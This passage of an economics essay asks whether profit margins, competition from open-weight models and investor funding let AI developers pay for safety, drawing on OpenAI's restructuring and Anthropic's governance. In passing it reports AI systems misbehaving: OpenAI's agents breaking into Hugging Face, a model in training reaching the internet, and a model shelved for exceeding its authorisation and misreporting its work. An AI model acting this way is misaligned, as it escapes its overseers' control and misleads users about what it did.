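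Gaynor and Vogt (2003), in *Competition Among Hospitals*, estimated that nonprofit hospitals in California had lower marginal costs and prices than for-profits in 1995, but higher markups. A simulated merger that created a near-monopoly in one county raised prices by up to 58%, and the rise would not have been much smaller if the merged hospitals had been nonprofits. Lower costs give managers financial slack, but they may not use it to benefit patients.

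Nonprofits also face less risk of takeover. Cato Institute's *Control Without Ownership* reports that hospital systems acquired 4.8% of for-profit hospitals each year, and that the rate was 2 percentage points lower for similar nonprofits. Weak finances made a nonprofit more likely to be taken over, but neglecting its mission, through poor care or a lack of charity, did not.

Careful could survive in the same way if it had a cost advantage at least as large as its safety cost and a rival without that advantage set the price. Nonprofit status is unlikely to provide that advantage in frontier AI. A tax exemption on profits is worth little to a developer that is losing money, and a nonprofit can't raise money by selling its own shares. That restriction led OpenAI to change its legal form.

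### OpenAI's changes of legal form

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in December 2015. In its founding announcement, it said it wanted to benefit humanity without having to earn a financial return. It had $1 billion in pledges, but by its later account, donors gave it about $130 million.

In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors. Anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. ChatGPT came out more than three years later, so competition for customers can't explain this change. OpenAI was competing with Google and others for researchers and computing power, and it needed investors' money to do so.

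OpenAI's nonprofit board used its control in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days with a mostly new board. The nonprofit's legal powers had not changed, but the episode showed how hard it was to use them against the people the business depended on.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would own shares but give up control. OpenAI said investors putting in large sums wanted conventional shares. Some investors had already made their funding partly conditional on a restructuring.

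Elon Musk, a co-founder who now ran a competitor, was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its original purpose. In April 2025, former employees, legal scholars and AI researchers argued in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, that the plan would remove the protections OpenAI had once called essential, including nonprofit control and the caps on profit. They asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. Attorneys general oversee charities' assets, so OpenAI needed to satisfy them.

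In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. In a letter to staff, Altman said the capped-profit structure had made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. He added that Anthropic and xAI were already public benefit corporations. The letter is unusually direct evidence that a developer considered its rivals when choosing its legal form, although Altman had an interest in presenting the change as normal.

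OpenAI completed the recapitalisation in October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value grew enough. Microsoft received about 27%. The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety and security committee can stop a model's release. The terms agreed with Delaware require directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns on questions of safety and security.

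The profit caps disappeared. Suppose, as a simplification, that investors' capped claims totaled $1 trillion and the nonprofit received only what was left. If the company eventually paid out $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the caps, but a 26% stake would bring it $312 billion. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the caps, but the stake would bring it only $1.3 trillion. The caps would have given it more only if the total payout exceeded about $1.35 trillion. So the nonprofit gave up part of its claim on an extreme success in return for more money from a moderate one. The right to extra shares would recover some of the difference. Critics cared about the extreme case because the caps existed to stop a few investors from owning most of the wealth that a very powerful AI might create.

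### What hospitals can and cannot explain about OpenAI

Hospitals usually keep their legal form when competition changes their behaviour. Only about 7% of the hospitals in Duggan's first study changed ownership type between 1987 and 1995, and nearly as many went from for-profit to nonprofit as the other way. OpenAI changed its form twice in under seven years because it wanted more capital than donors would give. Unlike a frontier AI developer, a hospital can remain a local nonprofit for decades without raising billions of dollars to replace its main product every year. The survival of nonprofit hospitals is therefore poor evidence that a nonprofit could stay at the frontier of AI.

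Studies of hospital conversions suggest that a change of legal form can matter, but they disagree about how. The hospitals that converted to for-profit ownership had the largest rise in upcoding. Sloan's *Hospital Ownership Conversions* cites research in which patients of converted hospitals were more likely to die after going home, but the hospitals were no less willing to admit uninsured or Medicaid patients. Hospitals that convert are often already in trouble or under new management, so the conversion may not have caused these outcomes. OpenAI's 2025 recapitalisation was a smaller change than a charity hospital's sale to a company, because OpenAI had already been selling products through a for-profit arm for years.

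The hospital evidence is more useful for judging the powers the foundation kept. The nonprofit hospitals Duggan studied had legal control of their own affairs and still pursued the same payments as for-profits, and their boards seemed more interested in profit where for-profits were common. A foundation that can appoint directors will protect safety only if it appoints people willing to lose money for the sake of safety. When the recapitalisation took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had long argued that the nonprofit didn't really control the business.

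A better test would be a case where the company wanted to release a profitable model and the foundation's committee stopped it. OpenAI's training pause in summer 2026 is weaker evidence, because an ordinary for-profit developer might also have paused after a break-in by its own agents.

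## Can profit margins pay for safety while cheap open-weight models push prices down?

A developer can cover the cost of pausing its training from rent, the profit beyond what it needs to stay in business, but only while customers lack an equally good and cheaper alternative. Open-weight models may provide that alternative, since anyone can download one and sell access to it without paying to train it.

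### How a margin pays for safety

In 1934, the economist Abba Lerner related a firm's profit margin to how strongly its customers react to price. The *elasticity* of demand, ε, is the percentage of its sales that a firm loses when it raises its price by 1%. The price rise earns the firm 1% more from the customers who stay and costs it the margin on the ε% who leave. At the most profitable price these amounts are equal, so

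(P − C)/P = 1/ε,

where P is the price and C is the cost of making one more sale.

If ε is 4, the margin is 25%. If Careful spends 5% of its revenue on testing new models, it keeps 20%. If ε is 20, the margin is only 5% and the same tests use up all of it.

These tests are a fixed cost. Monitoring every answer is a per-use cost, so it raises C and Careful will charge more. The table compares the two kinds of cost in markets where the price would otherwise be $100. The last column assumes the elasticity stays the same and rivals don't change their prices.

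| Elasticity | Margin | Left after tests costing 5% of revenue | Sales lost if monitoring adds $5 to the cost of each sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 17% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 42% |
| 20 | 5% | Nothing | 64% |

Elasticity is lower when products differ. Suppose Careful's customers each pay $100 and prefer its model to Quick's by amounts spread evenly between $0 and $25. If Careful charges $1 more, it loses the 4% whose preference was worth less than $1, so ε is 4. If the models are more alike and the preferences only run up to $5, the same increase loses 20% of customers and ε is 20. A developer can charge more if its model is better at something customers value, such as programming, or if leaving would force them to rebuild their own software. Safety can also let a developer charge more, but only to customers who want it and can recognise it.

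A developer with a high margin may still earn no rent, because Lerner's formula leaves out the cost of training. If Careful has $10 billion in annual revenue and a 50% margin on each sale, but spends $6 billion a year on training, it loses $1 billion a year before paying for any extra safety work.

Rents also last only as long as competitors stay out of the market. *Monopolistic Trades, Accuracy of Beliefs and the Persistence of Long-Run Profit* (Leoni, 2008) models a producer that misjudges how its costs and customers' demand are likely to change, so it buys the wrong amount of supplies in advance. Without competitors, it earns less than it could but stays profitable unless its beliefs are wildly wrong. Once a competitor with accurate beliefs enters, the mistaken firm's profit almost certainly falls towards zero. A safety cost is like such a mistake in that a firm without competitors can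 absorb it but may not be able to once they enter. But if Careful is better than Quick at predicting accidents that would cost it money, Careful is the accurate firm in this model.

### What managers do with slack

A high margin lets a developer pay for safety but gives its managers no reason to do so. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a firm as a coalition of managers, employees, shareholders and others who want different things. The firm has to give each group enough to keep it from leaving, and whatever it pays beyond that is slack. Slack grows in good years, and the firm can cut it in bad ones.

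In an AI company, the safety team competes for slack with researchers who want more computing power and sales staff who want lower prices. Suppose Careful has $1.5 billion of slack and spends $500 million of it on safety. If falling prices reduce the slack to $600 million, Careful can still afford the whole safety programme, but everyone else must share the remaining $100 million. The safety team will probably lose some of its money long before the company is in danger, unless someone powerful defends the team's budget.

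Managers may also spend slack on their own comfort. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested this in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), using laws that made hostile takeovers harder in many US states in the 1980s and early 1990s. Each law covered companies incorporated in that state, wherever their factories were, so they could compare factories in the same place owned by protected and unprotected companies.

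Protected firms paid their workers more, especially white-collar workers. They closed fewer old factories but also opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profitability fell. Their managers apparently used the protection to avoid difficult decisions. Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller later found that the laws hurt firms' performance only in industries with little competition, which suggests that managers need rents as well as protection to avoid such decisions.

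Neither study measured spending on public safety, and a founder who runs an AI company may care more about its mission than the average factory executive does. But stopping a launch means a fight with colleagues and investors, which a manager who wants a quiet life will avoid. The same manager might also build fewer data centres, which would slow the company down but wouldn't lead to more careful testing of its models.

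### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI repeatedly delayed its work for safety reasons in the second half of 2026, while it was trying to catch up with Anthropic in sales to businesses. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that Astra's slowed release could be the first time a frontier developer committed to holding back one of its own models over cyber risks.

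OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays". It put the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. At that rate, monitoring $10 billion of computing a year would cost $2 billion, or 4% of the $50 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI had by the end of September. Research may reduce the overhead, as it did for Anthropic's weapons filters.

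OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with tight limits on its use for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned customers that the safeguards might block legitimate work, including work that had little to do with security. Later that month, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI paused training, and ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it restarted on 1 October. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that during the pause, OpenAI used a vast amount of computing power to have its agents search for ways out of the training environment.

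OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorisation and told users what it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November.

Part of this was ordinary quality control. Customers might have punished OpenAI for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, because they don't want a model that exceeds its instructions and describes its work badly. The training pauses are better examples of costly safety, because customers would hardly have noticed if OpenAI had kept training. But another break-in could have brought lawsuits and new regulation, so OpenAI had selfish reasons to pause too.

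### What happened to OpenAI's business

The summer training pause did no visible harm to OpenAI's sales. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that revenue in July to September was also nearly three times that of a year earlier. But a company's current revenue comes from models it has already trained, so we should expect any harm from a training pause to come later. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, quotes an economist who attributed OpenAI's summer growth among business customers to GPT-5.6 Sol, which predated the pause.

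OpenAI's revenue stopped growing after September. Annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Some press reports in September had put the figure at $70 billion, but the difference does not reflect a fall in revenue. OpenAI attributed it to its partners' gross revenue, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary.

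The Journal's sources mostly blamed GPT-6.2's weak debut. But OpenAI didn't announce GPT-6.2 Astra until mid-November, so its debut doesn't explain why revenue didn't grow in October. The shelved model fits the timing better, because without it OpenAI had no new version of its best model for about ten weeks.

Spending data from Ramp, an American corporate card company, point to a wider slowdown. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that Ramp's customers spent only 1.65% more on AI in October than in September. Their spending on *tokens*, the small pieces of text that developers bill by, grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. If many customers had switched to Anthropic because OpenAI withheld a model, Anthropic's token sales should have grown faster than OpenAI's. However, the share of Ramp's businesses that paid Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points to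 44.8%, while OpenAI's share stayed at 40.6%.

Other data show a large swing towards Anthropic. Freedom Bunker describes a Journal chart in which OpenAI's share of business spending, measured against Anthropic, rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after GPT-6 came out, then fell to the mid-30s. The chart uses data from OpenRouter, whose customers can easily switch between many developers' models, so it probably exaggerates swings in the wider market. *Anthropic Aktie*, a German stock-market article, reports that OpenAI had 37.2% of token spending in Ramp's data for the week to 15 November, against Anthropic's 58.7%. That was before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, so disappointment with that model can't explain Anthropic's lead.

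Investors also became harder to persuade. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI sought $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation in September, but later reduced the round to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. The company also postponed its stock market listing to 2027.

But investors didn't single out OpenAI for its caution. UA.News' *AI token spending rose 1.5% in August–September* cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's expected valuation fell during October from $2 trillion to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion, a much steeper drop than OpenAI's. Anthropic recovered enough to raise $81 billion in November. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI was still struggling to close its smaller round by early December.

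The safety decisions may therefore have slowed OpenAI's growth, but falling prices, weaker demand and strong rivals could explain most or all of the stall. Even if shelving the model caused the entire shortfall, OpenAI lost about $12 billion in annualised revenue, or $1 billion a month, and it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September.

That money came largely from investors, so OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence on whether rents can pay for safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion, which is more than its revenue. A developer funded only by its own sales could not have operated at such a loss, let alone paused.

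### Cheaper tokens and cheaper frontier models

Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that the effective price businesses paid for tokens fell by 41% between March and early September. Kharazian then found that it fell another 21% in about a month in the autumn. Both figures are averages across Ramp's customers, and Phillips (2026) cautions in *The AI boom has a new complication* that no token price captures all activity.

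An average price can fall even if no developer cuts its prices. Suppose a frontier model costs $10 per million tokens and an older one costs $1. If customers buy equal amounts of both, the average is $5.50. If they start to use the older model for two thirds of their tokens, the average drops to $4, although neither price has changed. This shift needn't reduce a developer's margin on its best model, but cutting the $10 price would, unless the model also became cheaper to run.

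In the example, the frontier model's share of spending falls from 91% to 83%. On Ramp, the share that went to OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models instead rose in October, from 67.7% to 69.5%. So a move to older models probably doesn't explain that month's drop, and frontier prices must have fallen too. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* also identifies falling frontier prices as the main cause of the slowdown in spending. In September, OpenAI halved what businesses pay to use GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in their own software, and Anthropic made large cuts to the prices of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

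Revenue can still rise after a price cut if customers buy enough extra tokens. After a 41% cut, a developer needs to sell about 70% more tokens to earn the same revenue, and two and a half times as many to earn 50% more. Optimists expected sales to keep growing enough to raise revenue, citing the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Token spending on Ramp grew by 42% in July 2026, which seemed to support them, but by only 1.5% over August and September together. Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026) quotes Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, as saying that the "Jevons paradox broke", though he added that this might not last.

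October's figures imply that customers bought roughly 29% more tokens at a 21% lower price. That is a price elasticity of just over 1 for the whole market, though the true figure is probably lower because usage would have grown somewhat without the price cuts. A single developer faces a much higher elasticity, since it can win its rivals' customers by charging less. Each developer therefore has a reason to cut its price, but when they all do, they serve 29% more tokens for almost the same revenue. Their total cost of running the models rises unless the cost per token falls by at least 22%.

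Customers also have strong leverage to demand low prices. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of what Ramp's customers spend with OpenAI and Anthropic, so losing a few of them would hurt the two developers. Businesses tell Ramp Economics Lab that customers have more bargaining power than developers in contract negotiations, and the lab finds that switching models is getting easier for companies.

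OpenAI's adjusted operating margin improved from −150% in the second quarter to −109% in the third despite the price cuts, mostly because revenue grew faster than costs in percentage terms. In dollars, costs rose by about $4.1 billion and revenue by $3.3 billion, so the loss grew. The Russian report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) gives Anthropic's adjusted margin for the same quarter as 15%, but the two margins aren't directly comparable because the companies count sales through cloud partners differently. If a customer pays $100 through a partner that keeps $20, a $10 profit is a 10% margin on the full sale but a 12.5% margin on the developer's $80 share.

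### Which work open-weight models can take

In March, the best open-weight model trailed the leader on the Arena leaderboard by 3.3%, or about 50 points on a rating near 1,500. With that gap, people comparing the two models' answers would have preferred the leader's about 57% of the time. Few customers would pay much extra for that on an easy task, but it could be worth a lot of money on a long programming project, where one error can ruin the result.

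Several companies can offer the same open-weight model, and customers have little reason to care which company they use. Lerner's ε is therefore very large, and the price settles close to the cost of computing. A closed developer can then charge at most that price plus what its model's advantage is worth to the customer. The following example uses invented prices per million tokens and OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs.

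| | Programming | Sorting invoices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of an open-weight model | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Value of the closed model's advantage | $9.00 | $0.20 |
| Most that the closed developer can charge | $10.00 | $1.20 |
| Cost of running the closed model | $4.00 | $0.80 |
| Margin before monitoring | $6.00 | $0.40 |
| Cost of monitoring | $0.80 | $0.16 |
| Share of the margin that monitoring takes | 13% | 40% |

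Cheap open-weight models therefore threaten monitoring first on simple work, where the closed developer has little margin to spare. Losing monitoring there might do limited harm if developers use weaker models for that work. In research, OpenAI already requires its new monitoring only for models at least as capable as Sol. But weaker models can still do harm, especially if someone runs thousands of copies.

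Ramp's figures suggest that open-weight models receive little of what businesses spend on tokens. In the week to 15 November, OpenAI and Anthropic together received 95.9%, leaving 4.1% for every other developer, including closed ones such as Google and SpaceXAI. Open-weight models' share of use could be much higher than their share of spending. If the other developers' tokens cost a tenth as much on average, 4.1% of the spending would buy about 30% of the tokens. The figures also exclude the use of downloaded models that companies run on their own machines, and Ramp's customers include unusually many American technology firms.

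Most spending on cheaper models seems to go to OpenAI and Anthropic. Their strongest models received 69.5% of spending in October and, if the two measures are comparable, their cheaper models received about 26%. OpenAI is pursuing the market for cheaper models. In October it introduced GPT-6.1 Terra for tasks such as processing invoices, at half the price of two of its other models.

This cheaper work is growing. Customer service and support teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects these teams to prefer fast, inexpensive models. Engineering teams still accounted for 72%, and they have more use for the best model available.

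Glyman thinks simpler models could do perhaps most of the work that companies now buy frontier models for. He compares using a frontier model for such work to hiring someone with an IQ of 150 for a job that needs 120. At Ramp, he says, a background coding agent can take 10% longer if that halves the price. Ramp sells tools for controlling costs, so he has an interest in saying companies overspend. But if he is right, part of the margin on frontier models depends on customers who haven't yet noticed they could pay less.

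It's hard to say how much open-weight models contributed to the price cuts of 2026. OpenAI was trying to win business back from Anthropic when it halved its prices, and the share of Ramp's customers that paid SpaceXAI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October. A price war between closed developers could explain much of the drop in prices. Such a war is harder to end when a closed developer that raises its prices again may lose simpler work to open-weight models.

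When prices fell, OpenAI cut its own but kept taking precautions. In the same months, it expanded its monitoring and shelved a model. But its investors were covering its losses, so a developer that depends on its profit margin might have chosen differently.

The greater pressure may be on speed. If customers can get last year's abilities almost for free, a developer makes most of its profit between releasing a better model and cheap ones matching it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases". How much profit a delay costs depends on how followers catch up. If they distil the new model, they can't start until its developer releases it, so a delay postpones the profitable period without shortening it. If they make progress independently, the delay shortens it. For example, if an independently developed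 open-weight model were due to catch up in 30 weeks, six weeks of extra testing would use up a fifth of the profitable period, or two fifths if it were due in 15 weeks.

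## How long will investors fund costly safety?

A developer whose investors cover its losses, as OpenAI's did, can delay recovering its safety costs from customers as long as it convinces investors that the company will later be worth enough to justify those losses.

Suppose Careful needs $10 billion to keep going, and investors want a return of 20% a year. In five years their stake must be worth about $25 billion. If they expect the company to be worth $100 billion by then, they will ask for 25% of it. If extra testing lowers the expected value to $80 billion, they will ask for 31%. Careful's existing owners give up more of the company, but Careful keeps its staff and its precautions, even while it makes no profit. Investors have given billions to Safe Superintelligence, which had no product when it raised the money.

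Outside money therefore weakens selection by profit, but Careful has to persuade investors again whenever its cash runs low. If they expected Careful to be worth less than $25 billion, no stake would satisfy them, and it would have to close or drop its precautions. Even a company with a 90% chance of success in each funding round has only a 59% chance of getting through five.

Investors could in principle favor safety more than Alchian's market does, because they look ahead. If they think Quick may have a ruinous accident, they can pay less for its shares now. But they have little reason to discount the shares for harm that Quick will never have to pay for.

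### How a rival can attack a firm's funding

Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein's *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (1990) shows how a rich company can exploit a competitor's need for outside money. Investors in the model can't verify what a firm earns, so its managers could have a good year, report a bad one and keep the difference. The investors protect themselves by refusing to fund the firm again after a bad report.

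Suppose, with invented numbers, that Careful needs $5 billion at the start of each of two years and earns either $3 billion or $17 billion in each, with equal probability. In the second year, its managers have no later funding at stake, so they will always report $3 billion, hand that over and keep the rest, which averages $7 billion. After a good first year, they will therefore hand over up to $10 billion to get funded again. That is the $3 billion they can't hide plus the $7 billion they expect to keep in the second year. An investor who funds the second year only if they hand over the $10 billion makes $0.5 billion on average. If he promised to fund it regardless, the managers would always report $3 billion and he would lose $4 billion.

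Cutting off funding after a bad year keeps Careful's managers honest, but it also gives Quick a reason to undercut Careful. Quick, which funds itself, can lower its prices to give Careful a bad first year. Careful then loses its funding, and Quick has the market to itself in the second year. The investor could discourage this by sometimes funding Careful after a bad year, but he would expect to lose money if he did so more than about one time in nine.

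Investors in a large AI company can see audited accounts, so they know more than the investors in the model do. But they may struggle to tell whether sales fell because of a safety delay, a rival's price cut or bad management. Careful is most exposed if it has to raise money soon and competes with a company like Google or Meta, which can pay for AI with profits from its other businesses.

### Raising money in hot and cold markets

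Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf's *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013) examines how investors' moods affect which companies get started. It compares American start-ups that received their first venture capital between 1985 and 2004. Those first funded in hot markets, when venture investors were putting more money into new companies, were less likely to go public and more likely to go bankrupt. But those that did go public were worth more on their first day of trading, and they produced more patents, which other inventors cited more often.

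Start-ups that were funded in hot markets and survived did better than survivors funded at other times, which shouldn't have happened if investors had merely been careless. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf concluded that easy money lets investors back riskier and more original ideas. The pattern held when they used earlier fundraising by buyout funds to test whether the money itself was the cause. That fundraising tracks how much institutions want to invest in private companies but has little to do with the prospects of particular start-ups.

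A company that plans to spend heavily on safety is an unusual bet, so it probably finds its first backers more easily in a hot market. Anthropic started in 2021, a record year for venture capital. But such a company may struggle to raise money later. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) shows that investors may refuse to fund a sound company simply because they expect other investors to refuse it next time.

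A company can protect itself by raising more than it needs while money is easy to get. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic, for example, had raised $141 billion by June 2026 and still had more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. As in Dutta and Radner's model, a large reserve makes a run of bad years less dangerous. It also lets Anthropic choose when to raise money again.

### Will investors accept less from a careful company?

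Investors who value good conduct could help Careful by accepting a lower return from it, or by refusing to own Quick. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen examined the second possibility in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). When some investors sell a company's shares, others buy them, and ask for a slightly higher return because they now hold more of the same risk. If the boycotted shares are about as volatile as the market, the rise in the company's cost of capital is roughly

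m × d × (1 − ρ²) × γ/(1 − γ).

Here m is the extra return investors demand for holding stocks instead of safe assets, d is the boycotted companies' share of the market, ρ is the correlation between their returns and those of other companies, and γ is the boycotters' share of wealth. If ρ is close to 1, the boycotted stocks are nearly interchangeable with the rest, so the remaining investors hardly mind holding more of them.

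Berk and van Binsbergen estimated that responsible investors raised the cost of capital for companies they avoided by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. To change it by more than one percentage point, such investors would need to hold over 80% of all investable wealth.

AI companies might be harder to replace in a portfolio, but a boycott would still have a small effect. Suppose careless developers made up 10% of the market, their shares had a 0.7 correlation with other shares, and investors holding a fifth of all wealth boycotted them. With a market risk premium of 6%, the boycott would raise their cost of capital by about 0.08 percentage points, or $77 million a year on $100 billion of capital. By comparison, safety measures costing 5% of $10 billion in annual revenue would cost $500 million a year.

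*Climate Capitalists* (2023), by Niels Gormsen, Kilian Huber and Sangmin Oh, suggests the effect could be larger. They collected what executives told investors on calls about the cost of capital they used in making decisions. From 2016 on, greener firms put it about one percentage point lower than more polluting firms did. On $100 billion of capital, that is $1 billion a year, more than enough to pay for Careful's precautions. Managers act on the figure they believe, even if share prices don't support it. But some of them may have been thinking of future climate laws rather than investors' ethical concerns, and there is no comparable record of investors sorting AI companies by safety.

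A boycott can also backfire. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2023) that polluting firms became dirtier when their capital grew more expensive, while clean firms changed little when theirs became cheaper. Quick might likewise cut its remaining safety work if it ran short of money.

Berk and van Binsbergen's reasoning depends on other investors stepping in. That is easier in the stock market than in a private round, where only a few institutions can provide tens of billions of dollars and one committed backer could matter more. But Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic less because its directors must weigh the public benefit. Anthropic still sold its shares above the advertised price range, though nobody knows what an otherwise identical ordinary company would have fetched.

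### Backers that sell computing power

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are strategic backers, which means they gain from Anthropic in ways other than the return on its shares. They sell it computing power and offer its models to their own cloud customers. Mint's *Explained* reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the three companies' clouds.

Suppose a cloud company owns 15% of Careful and makes 30 cents of profit on each dollar of computing it sells. If Careful spends an extra $1 billion on that computing and gets nothing for it, the cloud company loses $150 million as a shareholder but gains $300 million as a supplier. It can therefore be more patient about Careful's losses than an ordinary investor. The cloud company earns the same whether the machines run safety tests or train the next model. But if Careful delays a release, the cloud company has less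 to sell to its own customers, and Careful may need fewer new data centres.

Amazon's terms fit this mixture of patience and impatience. According to Mint, Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and agreed to provide up to $15 billion in further financing, in $5 billion instalments that depend on Anthropic reaching milestones for computing capacity. If Anthropic expanded more slowly for safety reasons, it could receive that money late or not at all.

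The three companies also develop competing models, so any of them might gain if Anthropic slowed down. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Anthropic told investors these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Anthropic also said its business could suffer if suppliers restricted its computing power or charged more for it.

Investors can influence a company without having votes on its board. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board when the directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that pressure from Microsoft, venture investors and others brought him back. Microsoft also had the power to block OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports that Microsoft agreed to it in return for a large stake in the new company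 and changes to the terms of their partnership.

### Who controls Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 with five classes of shares. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes these classes based on Anthropic's registration statement.

| Class | Main holders | What they vote on | Claim on the company's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
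| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Choosing and removing a majority of directors | No |
| N | Strategic partners | Nothing, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |

The single Class F share keeps its 50.1% no matter how many new Class A shares Anthropic issues. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the share and a majority normally decides, so Dario Amodei can't control it alone. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the votes of Class A holders. If fewer than three eligible founders remain, the arrangement ends after a transition period.

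The trust appoints four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. They can't dismiss the chief executive or stop a model's release themselves, but they can appoint directors who would.

These rules block the usual ways investors punish a company for putting something ahead of profit. If the board delays a model, no fund can buy enough shares to replace it, and no rival can take Anthropic over without the founders' consent. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon will hold 14.6% of the company's stock after the listing, all of it in non-voting Class N shares. The protection should partly outlast the founders. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once Class F ends, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for an outsider to replace them all at once.

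The trust is less secure against the founders. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could terminate it, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that dissolving it now requires the agreement of all seven founders and a majority vote of voting shareholders, so any one founder can block it. But Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could join forces against the trustees in a dispute over holding back a model. Mowshowitz also thinks the founders and employees can overrule the trust, and regards it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

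Anthropic has given its founders the power to accept a safety cost that shareholders would reject, but also to release a model that the trustees would prefer to delay.

### Bills that arrive whatever the founders decide

Anthropic's contracts for computing power put it under pressure that no vote can remove. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Bercea puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $81 billion at the end of October. At that rate, the payments due in that year would take 87% of revenue.

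Some of the total is flexible. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and permits. From March, Anthropic can end its contract with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice. At full capacity that contract costs $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times, so cancelling it would save about $37 billion a year. But Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $47.2 billion to Microsoft, over periods of about seven to ten years, even if it doesn't use the machines.

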